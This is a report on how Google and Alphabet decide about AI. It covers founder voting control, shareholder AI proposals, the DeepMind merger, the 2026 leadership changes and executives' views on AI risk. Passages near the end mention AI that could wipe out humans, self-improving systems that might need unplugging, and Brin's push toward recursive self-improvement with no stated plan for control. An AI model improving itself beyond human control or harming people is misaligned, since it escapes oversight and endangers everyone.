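# Google and Alphabet executives on AI: their strategy and their statements on risk

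## Who decides about AI at Google and Alphabet?

Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in September 1998 as a search engine. The company now also runs YouTube, the Android phone system and Google Cloud, which rents out computing power. It is one of a handful of firms that build the most capable AI models. Alphabet, a listed company, has been Google's parent since 2015. The laboratory that builds the models reports to the chief executive, who answers to a board elected by the shareholders. Page and Brin together hold a majority of the shareholders' votes.

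Google's AI research developed in two groups. Google set up Google Brain in 2011 as an in-house team for deep learning, the method of training large artificial neural networks on data. In 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. In April 2023 the company merged the two into Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. The chatbot app is also called Gemini. Executives also speak of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI systems, including its own successors, with little or no human work. Google published rules for its own AI work, the AI Principles, in 2018 and rewrote them in February 2025.

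### The parent, the subsidiary and the people in charge

Alphabet (2026) describes itself as a collection of companies, the largest of which is Google. The others, such as the self-driving car company Waymo, are small by comparison. Alphabet's "Other Bets" brought in $1.5 billion of its $402.8 billion in revenue in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a firm that sells data from company filings. The distinction between Google and Alphabet has mattered little for decisions about AI since December 2019, when Sundar Pichai, already Google's chief executive, also became Alphabet's.

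The table lists the main offices. Dates for directors and current executive officers come from Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sends to shareholders before they vote. Dates for the August 2026 leadership overhaul come from the staff memos in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026).

| Person | Offices and dates |
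| --- | --- |
| Eric Schmidt | Chief executive of Google, 2001–2011; executive chairman of Google, then of Alphabet, 2011–January 2018 |
| Larry Page | Chief executive of Google, 1998–2001 and 2011–2015, and of Alphabet, 2015–2019; director since 1998 |
| Sergey Brin | President of Alphabet, 2015–2019; director since 1998 |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive of Google since October 2015 and of Alphabet since December 2019 |
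| Ruth Porat | Chief financial officer, May 2015–July 2024; president and chief investment officer since September 2023 |
| Anat Ashkenazi | Chief financial officer since July 2024 |
| Kent Walker | Google's head of global affairs and chief legal officer from June 2018; president of global affairs and chief legal officer of both companies since November 2021 |
| James Manyika | Senior vice president for technology and society from 2022, with Google Research added in 2023 |
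| John Giannandrea | Head of search and AI at Google, 2016–2018; then left for Apple |
| Jeff Dean | Head of Google AI, 2018–2023; chief scientist, 2023–August 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of DeepMind, then of Google DeepMind, until August 2026; since then chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer of Google DeepMind until August 2026; since then its head, as senior vice president |

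Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and now oversees Gemini development, frontier model research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers. Hassabis gave up day-to-day management and advises both men. Dean left to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation in which Google will invest, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

Walker's role is unusually broad. His teams handle responsible AI development and content policy, as well as lawsuits, regulators and lobbying. The executive who answers for how carefully Google builds AI is therefore also its chief advocate before courts and governments. This may mean that someone senior argues for caution, since a lawyer sees the liabilities early, but the two duties can conflict.

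### The founders' votes

Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in December 2019. Both stayed on the board, and Brin has since worked informally on Gemini. Their formal power comes from a class of shares.

Alphabet has three classes of shares: Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. On April 6, 2026, the date that determined who could vote at that year's shareholder meeting, there were 5.82 billion Class A shares, 836 million Class B shares and 5.46 billion Class C shares. Class B thus made up 6.9% of all shares and 58.9% of the votes. Page owned 46.5% of Class B and Brin 42.9%, which gave Page 27.4% of all votes and Brin 25.3%. Together they had 52.7% of the votes with about 6% of the shares. Pichai owned 227,560 Class A shares, which gave him less than 0.01% of the votes.

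The founders' control is durable. Class B shares become ordinary Class A shares when their owner sells them, so a buyer does not get the founders' ten votes a share. Alphabet can also issue new stock without diluting the founders' votes by using non-voting Class C shares, the class it gives employees as stock pay. A large sale of new stock in June 2026 made almost no difference. Alphabet said in the prospectus that Class B shares would carry 58.83% of the votes after the offering.

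Shareholders elect the board by a majority of votes and can remove directors with or without cause. The board appoints the executive officers, who serve at its discretion. Acting together, Page and Brin could replace the directors and, through them, Pichai. Management decides whether to release a model and how much to spend on training it, without a shareholder vote.

The same arithmetic applies to any proposal from outside investors. Suppose the founders cast 51% of the votes, all against. If half of the remaining votes support the proposal, the published result is 24.5% in favor. If all of them do, the result is 49% and the proposal still fails.

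Page and Brin have a larger share of the votes cast than of all possible votes, because many small investors do not vote and the founders presumably do. On most items at the June 2026 meeting, shareholders cast about 12.4 billion of a possible 14.2 billion votes. If Page and Brin voted all their shares, they had about 60% of the votes cast, and a proposal backed by half of the other votes cast would have received roughly 20% support.

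### What shareholders asked for

Proposals about AI appeared gradually on Alphabet's shareholder ballot. In 2023 the closest to an AI proposal was a request for more disclosure about Google's algorithmic systems, including those that target advertisements. It failed, as did three proposals in 2024, which the brokerage Futu listed in its summary of the meeting: one on AI principles and oversight, one on misinformation from generative AI, and one for a human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising policies.

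In 2025 shareholders rejected three more proposals on AI, as Alphabet had urged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, filed one of them, which called for a yearly report on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly in AI. It received 12.37% of the vote, according to *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* from PRI, a network of investors. If the founders cast about the same share of the votes as in 2026, about 31% of the other votes supported the proposal. Inspire Investing and the Shareholder Association for Research & Education filed the other two, on risks to free speech and human rights.

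The 2026 ballot had four proposals on AI, and the board opposed them all:

- The National Legal and Policy Center returned with its request on data. The board answered that Google already tracks the origin and use of the data behind its AI systems, and that since 2023 publishers have been able to keep their sites out of its AI training.
- Vancity Investment Management asked for an outside assessment of what more Alphabet could do against false information from its AI. It cited a test by the rating firm NewsGuard in which Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time. The board pointed to the AI Principles, to more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which a Google team tried to provoke bad output, and to SynthID, a hidden watermark for AI-made content.
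- The Shareholder Association for Research & Education, for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, wanted formal oversight of AI written into the charter of the board's Audit Committee. The board replied that all its directors already oversee AI.
- Inspire Investing asked for a report on water use and AI development. The board considered its existing environmental reports sufficient.

In a fifth proposal, investors led by NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan asked Alphabet to move to one vote per share within seven years. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* includes the investors' argument that Alphabet takes the public's money but denies the public an equal voice. The board said the current structure provides long-term stability and the "strategic flexibility" that a competitive industry requires.

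Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so any figure for outside support is an estimate. One method subtracts only the votes of Page and Brin and assumes they voted every share with the board. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* subtracts every Class B vote, including those of other early insiders, which gives higher figures.

| 2026 proposal | Support as cast | Without the founders' votes (estimate) | Without any Class B votes (estimate) |
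| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report on AI data usage | 12.2% | 30.9% | 37.6% |
| Assessment of AI misinformation | 9.3% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| AI oversight in a committee charter | 3.7% | 9.4% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| One vote per share | 31.1% | 78.7% | 95.9% |

The founders' shares reversed the outcome on equal voting, as they have for years. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) records 3.94 billion votes for a similar proposal and 8.87 billion against, or about 31% support. Founder control also made the defeat of the four AI proposals certain, but on either estimate all four would have lost without it, so most outside investors who voted sided with the board or abstained. An investor who voted against a report may still care about the risk but believe the board when it says that it already publishes enough. In any case, each AI proposal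 was framed as a request to the company.

### The board's oversight of AI

Alphabet's full board oversees AI. Seven of its ten members are independent directors, and the other three are Page, Brin and Pichai. The nearest thing to an AI committee is the Risk and Compliance Committee, which the board created in October 2025 and which met once that year. Roger Ferguson, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, chairs it, and the other members are Martin Chávez and Robin Washington. The same three people form the Audit Committee.

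According to the charter summary in Alphabet's proxy statement, the committee is responsible for overseeing the company's principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks and its compliance with the law. It also reviews what management does about those risks and can investigate where it sees fit, with access to all records and employees. The summary does not mention AI, but the board told shareholders that the committee's remit covers such risks "including those related to AI, as needed". Two other committees have related duties. The Audit Committee oversees infrastructure and its capacity, and the Compensation Committee oversees AI talent. Page, Brin and Pichai make up an Executive Committee for high-level business and strategic matters, which did not meet in 2025.

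The Canadian pension plan and its allies objected that the October 2025 revision removed oversight of civil and human rights from a committee charter just as Alphabet's spending on AI climbed. They said Alphabet had added that oversight in 2020. They named Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast as companies that have assigned AI oversight to a board committee. In its reply, the board did not dispute the removal. It argued that broad categories let the committees adapt as risks change, and listed human rights among the areas AI may affect.

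Broad wording lets a committee take up a new danger without first amending its charter. But "as needed" also leaves the committee to judge when AI deserves its time, and gives outsiders no stated duty to check it against. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the charter proposal with influencing the company, because the board created the Risk and Compliance Committee before the vote. However, the investors had already described and criticized that October change in the proposal itself, which suggests that the proposal did not prompt it.

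### Who pays for AI, and who manages the money

Ruth Porat became Google's chief financial officer in May 2015, after holding the same post at the bank Morgan Stanley. In September 2023 she also became president and chief investment officer of Alphabet and Google. She remained chief financial officer until July 2024, when Anat Ashkenazi joined from the drug maker Eli Lilly and took over the post. Ashkenazi now speaks to investors about the spending plans, and Porat has become a public advocate of the investment.

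Alphabet's finances have changed fundamentally since Porat handed over the role of chief financial officer. The figures below are in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it spends on property and equipment, now mostly data centers, servers and chips for Alphabet.

| Period | Capital spending | Cash from operations | Free cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
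| 2023 | 32.3 | 101.7 | about 69 |
| 2024 | 52.5 | 125.3 | about 73 |
| 2025 | 91.4 | 164.7 | about 73 |
| January–September 2026 | 132.0 | 127.1 | about –5 |

Between 2023 and 2025 Alphabet's capital spending nearly tripled, but free cash flow held steady because the advertising and cloud businesses brought in about as much extra cash as the data centers consumed. In the second quarter of 2026 free cash flow turned negative for the first time in the company's history (Fortune, 2026), and in the third it fell to minus $9.1 billion. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) attributes part of the third-quarter drop to other causes, including tax payments, unpaid customer bills and a build-up of inventory. But capital spending that quarter, at $51.4 billion, was more than even the $48.4 billion that operations had produced a year earlier.

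Alphabet expects capital spending of about $200 billion for 2026 and $300 billion for 2027, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. To help pay for this, the company has raised outside money. In June 2026 it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion in equity, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and it bought back no stock, after buying back $45.7 billion in 2025. Its commitments to future payments came to $1.08 trillion, some of them extending past 2031, as Rijo reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Three months earlier they were a little over $800 billion.

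Porat has defended the program by arguing that data centers create jobs and spread energy costs over more customers, as *Google's Ruth Porat on AI's data centers, energy costs, and job creation* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reported in June 2026. Her argument about energy costs is sound where a grid has fixed costs to share and spare capacity. Where a data center requires new power plants and lines, household bills depend on how much of the new cost regulators assign to the data center.

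In October, Porat argued for the spending at a conference, saying "You must invest for long-term growth" and adding that by the time a company needs the investment, it is too late to make it (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). She was optimistic but also warned about AI's possible downsides (Brady, 2026, *Alphabet's Ruth Porat brings a pragmatic optimism to the AI race*). Days later, she responded to a warning from the investment bank Jefferies that the AI boom would most likely end in a massive destruction of American capital (Shontell, 2026, *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*).

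Demand gives her some support. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, to $30.7 billion, and its profit margin widened. But Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% on the evening of the results because investors worried about slower growth in search as well as about cash. A lower share price makes further stock sales more expensive for Alphabet, and this is the main way outside shareholders can put pressure on its AI spending while Page and Brin hold most of the votes.

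## How did Google's AI laboratories come under one command?

For nine years Google ran two separate AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. DeepMind's founders spent much of that time trying to win legal independence. Pichai instead merged the laboratories in 2023 and gave the new unit the Gemini app in 2024. In August 2026 he replaced the unit's founding chief executive with a manager who works at Google's headquarters.

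### Two laboratories

Jeff Dean, his Google colleague Greg Corrado and Stanford professor Andrew Ng started Google Brain in 2011. Dean had joined Google in 1999 and, with Sanjay Ghemawat, had written much of the software that lets thousands of cheap computers work on one job. Deep learning needed computing on that scale. In 2012 the Brain team used 16,000 processor cores to train a neural network on unlabeled images from YouTube, and part of the network learned to respond to cats. Brain's methods improved Google products, first in speech recognition and later in translation. They needed so much computing that Google designed its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

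Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, and for years it had nothing to sell. Google bought it in January 2014. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, reportedly led the deal after Facebook had courted the company without success, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. Google did not disclose the price, which people familiar with the deal put at about $650 million. Page explained why Google wanted DeepMind at the TED conference that March. He showed its software learning to play video games and imagined applying the same ability to people's schedules and information needs.

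DeepMind's founders wanted money for long-term research but feared for their independence, so they sold to Google on conditions. One was a joint ethics board to set rules for what Google could do with the technology, according to a report from The Information relayed in The Verge's *Google's DeepMind acquisition might be about search, not robots*. Hassabis later said that Google had also agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. 9to5Google, citing a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*, described a further contract meant to stop Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. According to the profile, the contract would put any AGI DeepMind built under the ethics board's control.

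Google never published these terms or named the board's members. The public knows of the terms only from the sellers and reporters, and outsiders have had no way to check whether Google kept to them.

The Verge noted that early reports also described DeepMind's staff as answering to Dean. In practice, DeepMind kept its own chief executive, London office and research program. Google therefore had two groups that hired from the same small pool of researchers and got their computing power from the same parent company.

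### Pichai's "AI-first" company

Sundar Pichai took over Google in October 2015. In a letter to shareholders the next April, he predicted that computing would move from a mobile-first to an AI-first world. At Google's developer conference in May 2017, he said the company was rethinking all its products accordingly. For the product teams, this meant replacing handwritten rules with systems that learn from data.

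Search was the most important case, because it earned most of the money. Amit Singhal, who had run search for years and was known for preferring hand-written rules, retired in February 2016. John Giannandrea, who had joined Google in 2010 when it bought his company, Metaweb, and already led its work on machine learning, succeeded him. Giannandrea kept AI when he took over search, so one executive ran both the research and the product that stood to gain most from it.

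Google split the job again in April 2018, giving search to Ben Gomes and AI to Dean. Within days, Apple hired Giannandrea to lead its own AI work. Dean now ran Google's central AI research, including Google Brain, but DeepMind remained outside his control.

The best-known dispute of Dean's time as head of Google AI came in December 2020. Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, and managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru said Google then fired her. Dean told staff that the paper had ignored relevant research and that Google had accepted her resignation.

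### DeepMind's attempt to leave

When Google reorganized itself under Alphabet in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate Alphabet company, as Waymo later did. Ruth Porat and other executives opposed it, according to people familiar with the effort. They argued that AI was too important strategically, and that DeepMind had only one customer, Google. DeepMind's founders kept trying, and at a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, its leaders told employees that they planned to break away.

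DeepMind's founders proposed several ways to make it more independent, including a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. According to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the reasoning behind the nonprofit-style structure was that no single company should control AI as powerful as the founders hoped to build. But Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted a return on its money.

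Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. From then on, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). This was far from the founders' aim, since the company that stood to profit from the work would employ most of the reviewers.

A legal separation might not have given DeepMind much freedom. Its British accounts show more than $7.8 billion in revenue over the five years to 2024, all of it from other parts of Alphabet. An independent DeepMind would still have needed Google's money and chips, at least until it found other backers.

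### ChatGPT and the merger

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot was based on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. Google had its own conversational model, LaMDA, but had not made it generally available. In December, Dean told staff that Google had more reputation to lose from wrong answers than a small startup, and so had to move more conservatively.

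Google had been cautious, but it soon became alarmed about search. It declared a "code red", as Nolan (2026) wrote in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, a Fortune article based partly on interviews with DeepMind engineers. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Pichai also brought Page and Sergey Brin into meetings about the response.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, although a telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. Reporters noticed the error on February 8, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day. The mistake was minor, but Microsoft had shown a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology on February 7, and investors were already asking whether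 Google could keep its dominance in search.

On April 20, 2023, Pichai announced the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind. Both labs had built large language models, PaLM at Brain and Gopher and Chinchilla at DeepMind. Each new generation of models needed far more chips than the last, so competing projects inside one company had become expensive. Pichai said that a single team backed by Google's computing power would make faster progress. Hassabis became chief executive of the merged lab. Dean became chief scientist, with a leading part in the new Gemini models but no large organization to manage. James Manyika took over the rest of Google Research.

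In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, from June 2025, Pichai likened merging Brain and DeepMind to being told to "take Stanford and MIT and then put them together". He said Brain had run many different projects that its researchers started themselves, while DeepMind had a strong vision of how to build AGI. Hassabis was the natural choice to lead the combined lab, he said, because Dean had found that management took too much of his time and wanted to return to scientific work. Pichai admitted to "a few sleepless nights" but thought the company had managed the transition well.

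Hassabis was reportedly less content. In 2024 The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* relayed a report in The Information that the emphasis on commercial products frustrated him and he had considered leaving Google before the merger. The report relied on unnamed insiders, and Pichai was speaking two years later about his own decision. Still, the two accounts are compatible, because Hassabis had gained command of all of Google's most important AI research and, with it, responsibility for the products that DeepMind had once avoided.

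### Gemini moves to the center

In April 2024 Pichai moved the teams in Google Research that built AI models into Google DeepMind. In October he added the team behind the Gemini app, which put a laboratory that had begun with no product in charge of one of Google's main consumer services. The app team, then led by Sissie Hsiao, had belonged to the part of Google that runs search. Pichai wrote that closer contact would improve feedback between the app and the researchers and get new models to users sooner.

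In June 2025 Pichai gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, the new title of chief AI architect and made him a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*. Kavukcuoglu had worked there since DeepMind's early days and had started its deep learning team. He moved from London to Mountain View, California, for the new role, which was to build Gemini into products across Google.

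In the months after the move, Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in Gemini's development while some DeepMind leaders lost influence, four people told Cai (2026) for the Reuters article *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. Even before the move, Kavukcuoglu, not Hassabis, was the main contact for Google Cloud, which sells AI to businesses and competes with DeepMind for scarce TPUs.

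### Brin's return

Sergey Brin had held no executive post since 2019. The Wall Street Journal reported that he began working with Google's AI researchers after ChatGPT appeared, and that by mid-2023 he was in the office three or four days a week. Google's first technical report on Gemini, published that December, listed him as a contributor. Pichai told Lex Fridman that Brin was often with the top researchers in Mountain View, looking at loss curves, which are graphs of a model's error during training.

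In February 2025 Brin wrote to the Gemini staff that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" of productivity, and recommended that they come to the office at least every weekday. The New York Times, which obtained the memo, reported that it did not change Google's official policy of three days a week in the office. Brin also urged the engineers to use Google's AI more to write code, and told them that the final race to AGI was under way.

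Staff were divided about the pace. One DeepMind engineer, who had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time, said that people burn out when the crunch never ends. The engineer described Brin to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on" but reported never seeing Hassabis walking around the Gemini offices. A Google spokesperson replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View.

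In April 2026, after Anthropic had previewed its Claude Mythos model, Brin spoke to hundreds of employees at a town hall and urged the laboratory to move faster. Cai learned of the remarks from one person who asked not to be named. Cai's article also reports, again from a single source, that Brin has used his standing as co-founder to direct resources toward particular areas, including recursive self-improvement. Google declined to answer questions about Brin's recent involvement, and it is unknown how many people or chips moved as a result.

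If the account is right, Brin influences AI research without the formal responsibility that Pichai or Kavukcuoglu has. He also holds about a quarter of the shareholders' votes and sits on the board that supervises Pichai, so a manager would find it hard to treat his advice as optional.

### The overhaul of August 2026

The merged laboratory overtook its rivals in November 2025 with its Gemini 3 model. OpenAI soon declared a "code red" of its own, but Google's lead was brief. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, then missed that date and two more. The head of the testing firm Artificial Analysis told Nolan that by August Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

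Google's main weakness was coding. One engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 Google had focused on protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals worked on coding and on agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Two of Cai's sources blamed limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders. Putting the laboratories under one command had evidently not settled those disagreements. In one week of June the laboratory also lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic.

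On August 5 Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Google DeepMind in place of Hassabis, who became its chair. Pichai and Hassabis presented this as a division of labor. Pichai wrote that Google had to speed up its work at the frontier, and that Hassabis, who had been spending much of his time on outside engagements, could now focus fully on shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. He also planned to do more at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, which he continues to lead.

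Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking supported the official version in Albergotti (2026), *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*. They said that nobody had pushed him out and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. Five of Cai's sources likewise said that Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year, so the announcement largely made an existing arrangement official.

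Cai nevertheless said the overhaul further reduced DeepMind's autonomy, which Google had been gradually limiting since 2014. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told an all-hands meeting on August 6 that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure, according to two people. Researchers under some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to work on subjects unrelated to training Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to their projects. One engineer told Nolan that losing a separate chief executive was a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

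A Google spokesperson disputed this, telling Nolan that power was not shifting to Mountain View, that much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. But Google also told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind. Scientists may well keep some freedom in how they do their research. But the founders had wanted protection from the parent company's decisions, and a laboratory headed by a Google senior vice president at headquarters has little such protection. Hassabis also reported to Pichai, but he was a founder with his own public standing and a record of resisting commercial demands. Kavukcuoglu rose through his work putting Gemini into Google's products.

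### Dean's departure and Gemini 4

The same announcement included Jeff Dean's departure after 27 years. He founded Discovery Loop with Ghemawat, his collaborator since Google's early years, and the AI researchers Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Dean and Vinyals were the original technical leaders of the Gemini model family. The new company is a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Dean told the New York Times that being outside a public company left room for decisions not purely in the company's financial interest, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

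Discovery Loop plans to build systems that propose, run and learn from thousands of experiments at a time. It will begin with machine learning research and use the results to improve its own technology before moving to other sciences. This is close to the recursive self-improvement that Brin reportedly wants Google to pursue. Alphabet has invested in the company and supplies its cloud computing, but does not direct its work. By December 2 the company had 43 people and had raised $1.2 billion from Alphabet and others, according to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026).

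More researchers left Google DeepMind during August. Some of those who spoke to Fortune (2026) felt that the focus on Gemini was displacing the open-ended science that had drawn academics to the laboratory. Rivals' cash offers and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public also contributed to the departures.

Google announced its next flagship model, Argon, on September 30 in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). It gave the model first to a small group of testers working on cybersecurity defense, then released it generally on October 13. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports Google's claim that Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, which measures performance on work in fields such as finance, law and coding. Google also reported that its engineers, using Argon in its coding tool, submitted over 35% more code written with AI agents and had to reverse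 nearly a third fewer changes.

Judging by these figures, Google seems to have fixed much of its weakness in coding, though the figures come from Google and one index cannot establish an overall lead. They are also weak evidence of whether the overhaul worked. Google said it was already training Gemini 4 before August 5, while Hassabis was still chief executive and Kavukcuoglu was already in charge of the models.

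## What have these executives said about AI risk and regulation?

Google's leaders have long disagreed about AI's dangers. Larry Page reportedly welcomed the idea that digital minds would succeed human ones. Eric Schmidt and John Giannandrea thought talk of catastrophe was overblown. Sundar Pichai has called for regulation since 2020. The company has favored national rules built on existing law and has signed voluntary commitments in the meantime.

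### Larry Page and the "speciesist" remark

Page's views on AI risk are known mostly through other people's accounts. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to reduce risks from powerful technologies, describes an argument between Page and Elon Musk at a party in Napa Valley on July 18, 2015. By Tegmark's account, Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He argued that the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free and did not try to stop or enslave them. His main worries were that "AI paranoia" would delay this future and that the military would take over AI. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page called him "specieist", meaning that Musk treated some life forms as inferior because they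 were made of silicon.

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party, Larry Page said that humans would merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best won, according to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times report by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023).

Musk's own version is harsher. He repeated the "specieist" story in court on April 28, 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*).

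Tegmark witnessed the argument and published his account long before the lawsuit, though he was not neutral, since Musk had pledged money for his institute's research program. He confirms the insult and Page's optimism, but only Musk reports that Page accepted human extinction. Musk owns a competing AI company and has often used the story to explain why he helped found OpenAI, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013, so the two men may have argued more than once. The difference between the accounts matters because expecting digital successors to be kind may simply be a mistake about the future, but not minding human extinction would mean that Page disagrees with most people about what is worth protecting.

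Page does not appear to have answered either account in public. His recorded remarks are older and concern what AI could do. In a 2000 interview he called AI "the ultimate version of Google". In 2007 he told a scientific meeting that some people at Google were trying to build AI on a large scale, and that it was closer than people thought. In 2014 he told the Financial Times that it made no sense to keep people in inefficient work just to preserve their jobs. He did not say in any of these remarks whether advanced AI might endanger humanity. Page has more votes at Alphabet than anyone else, and his current opinion on that question is unknown.

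### Schmidt and Giannandrea on catastrophe

In March 2016, Schmidt, then Alphabet's executive chairman, told an audience at Columbia University that people had little to fear from the rapid growth of AI. He argued that fears of computers running amok were the stuff of movies, according to *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs* (Roberts, 2016).

Schmidt set out his reasons that June with Sebastian Thrun, who had worked with him on self-driving cars. In *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidt and Thrun (2016) compared the alarm over AI to early fears of electricity and the Kodak camera, which faded once millions of people used those technologies. They agreed that doomsday scenarios were "worth thoughtful consideration", but said that AI at the time thrived only in narrow, repetitive tasks. They also pointed to safety research at Google and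 elsewhere, including work on making sure that people can interrupt an AI system. They concluded that their excitement far outweighed the "hypothetical, long-term concerns".

Their description of AI in 2016 was accurate. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had just beaten a Go champion, could only play Go. But the worry was about later systems, and the narrowness of the early ones did little to address it. The historical comparison is also selective, since it leaves out nuclear weapons, a less reassuring example.

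Schmidt changed his emphasis after leaving Alphabet. In May 2023 he told a Wall Street Journal conference that AI posed an existential risk, which he defined as many people harmed or killed. In December 2024 he said on ABC that once a computer could improve itself, people would need to think seriously about unplugging it.

Giannandrea, then head of search and AI, was more dismissive. He told the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in September 2017 that the leap to worrying about a superhuman intelligence was "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible". Weeks later he told MIT Technology Review that the real safety question was biased data, which would make the systems trained on it biased too. His case for putting bias first was reasonable, since companies were already selling software that influenced decisions about loans and prison sentences, but it did not show that the longer-term danger was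 unreal.

Others at Google took that danger more seriously at the time. Kent Walker, already one of its most senior lawyers, attended a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015, as did DeepMind's three founders and James Manyika, then at the consultancy McKinsey. Tegmark, who helped organize it, lists them all in a group photograph. In June 2016 researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential early agenda for technical safety research. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic.

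### Brin and Dean

Sergey Brin's most careful statement on AI risk is the 2017 Founders' Letter, which he published in April 2018. He called the revival of AI "the most significant development in computing in my lifetime" and asked how it would affect employment, whether it was fair, how it might manipulate people and whether it was safe. He wrote that safety concerns ranged from "fears of sci-fi style sentience" to checking the performance of self-driving cars. He promised that Alphabet would proceed with "deep responsibility, care, and humility". Brin raised the right questions, but he did not estimate how serious any of the dangers was or commit Alphabet to anything specific. Google issued its AI Principles two months later.

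Since returning to work on Gemini, Brin has talked far more about speed. In the February 2025 memo that recommended 60-hour weeks, he complained that Google could not "keep building nanny products" full of filters. At Google's developer conference that May, he predicted AGI before 2030, slightly earlier than Demis Hassabis did. In December 2025, he told an audience at Stanford that Google had been too scared to put chatbots in front of people because they "say dumb things". These complaints are about embarrassing answers and overcautious products, and someone who shares them could still fear superintelligence. But Brin has also reportedly steered resources toward recursive self-improvement, and he has not publicly explained how Google would keep that process under control.

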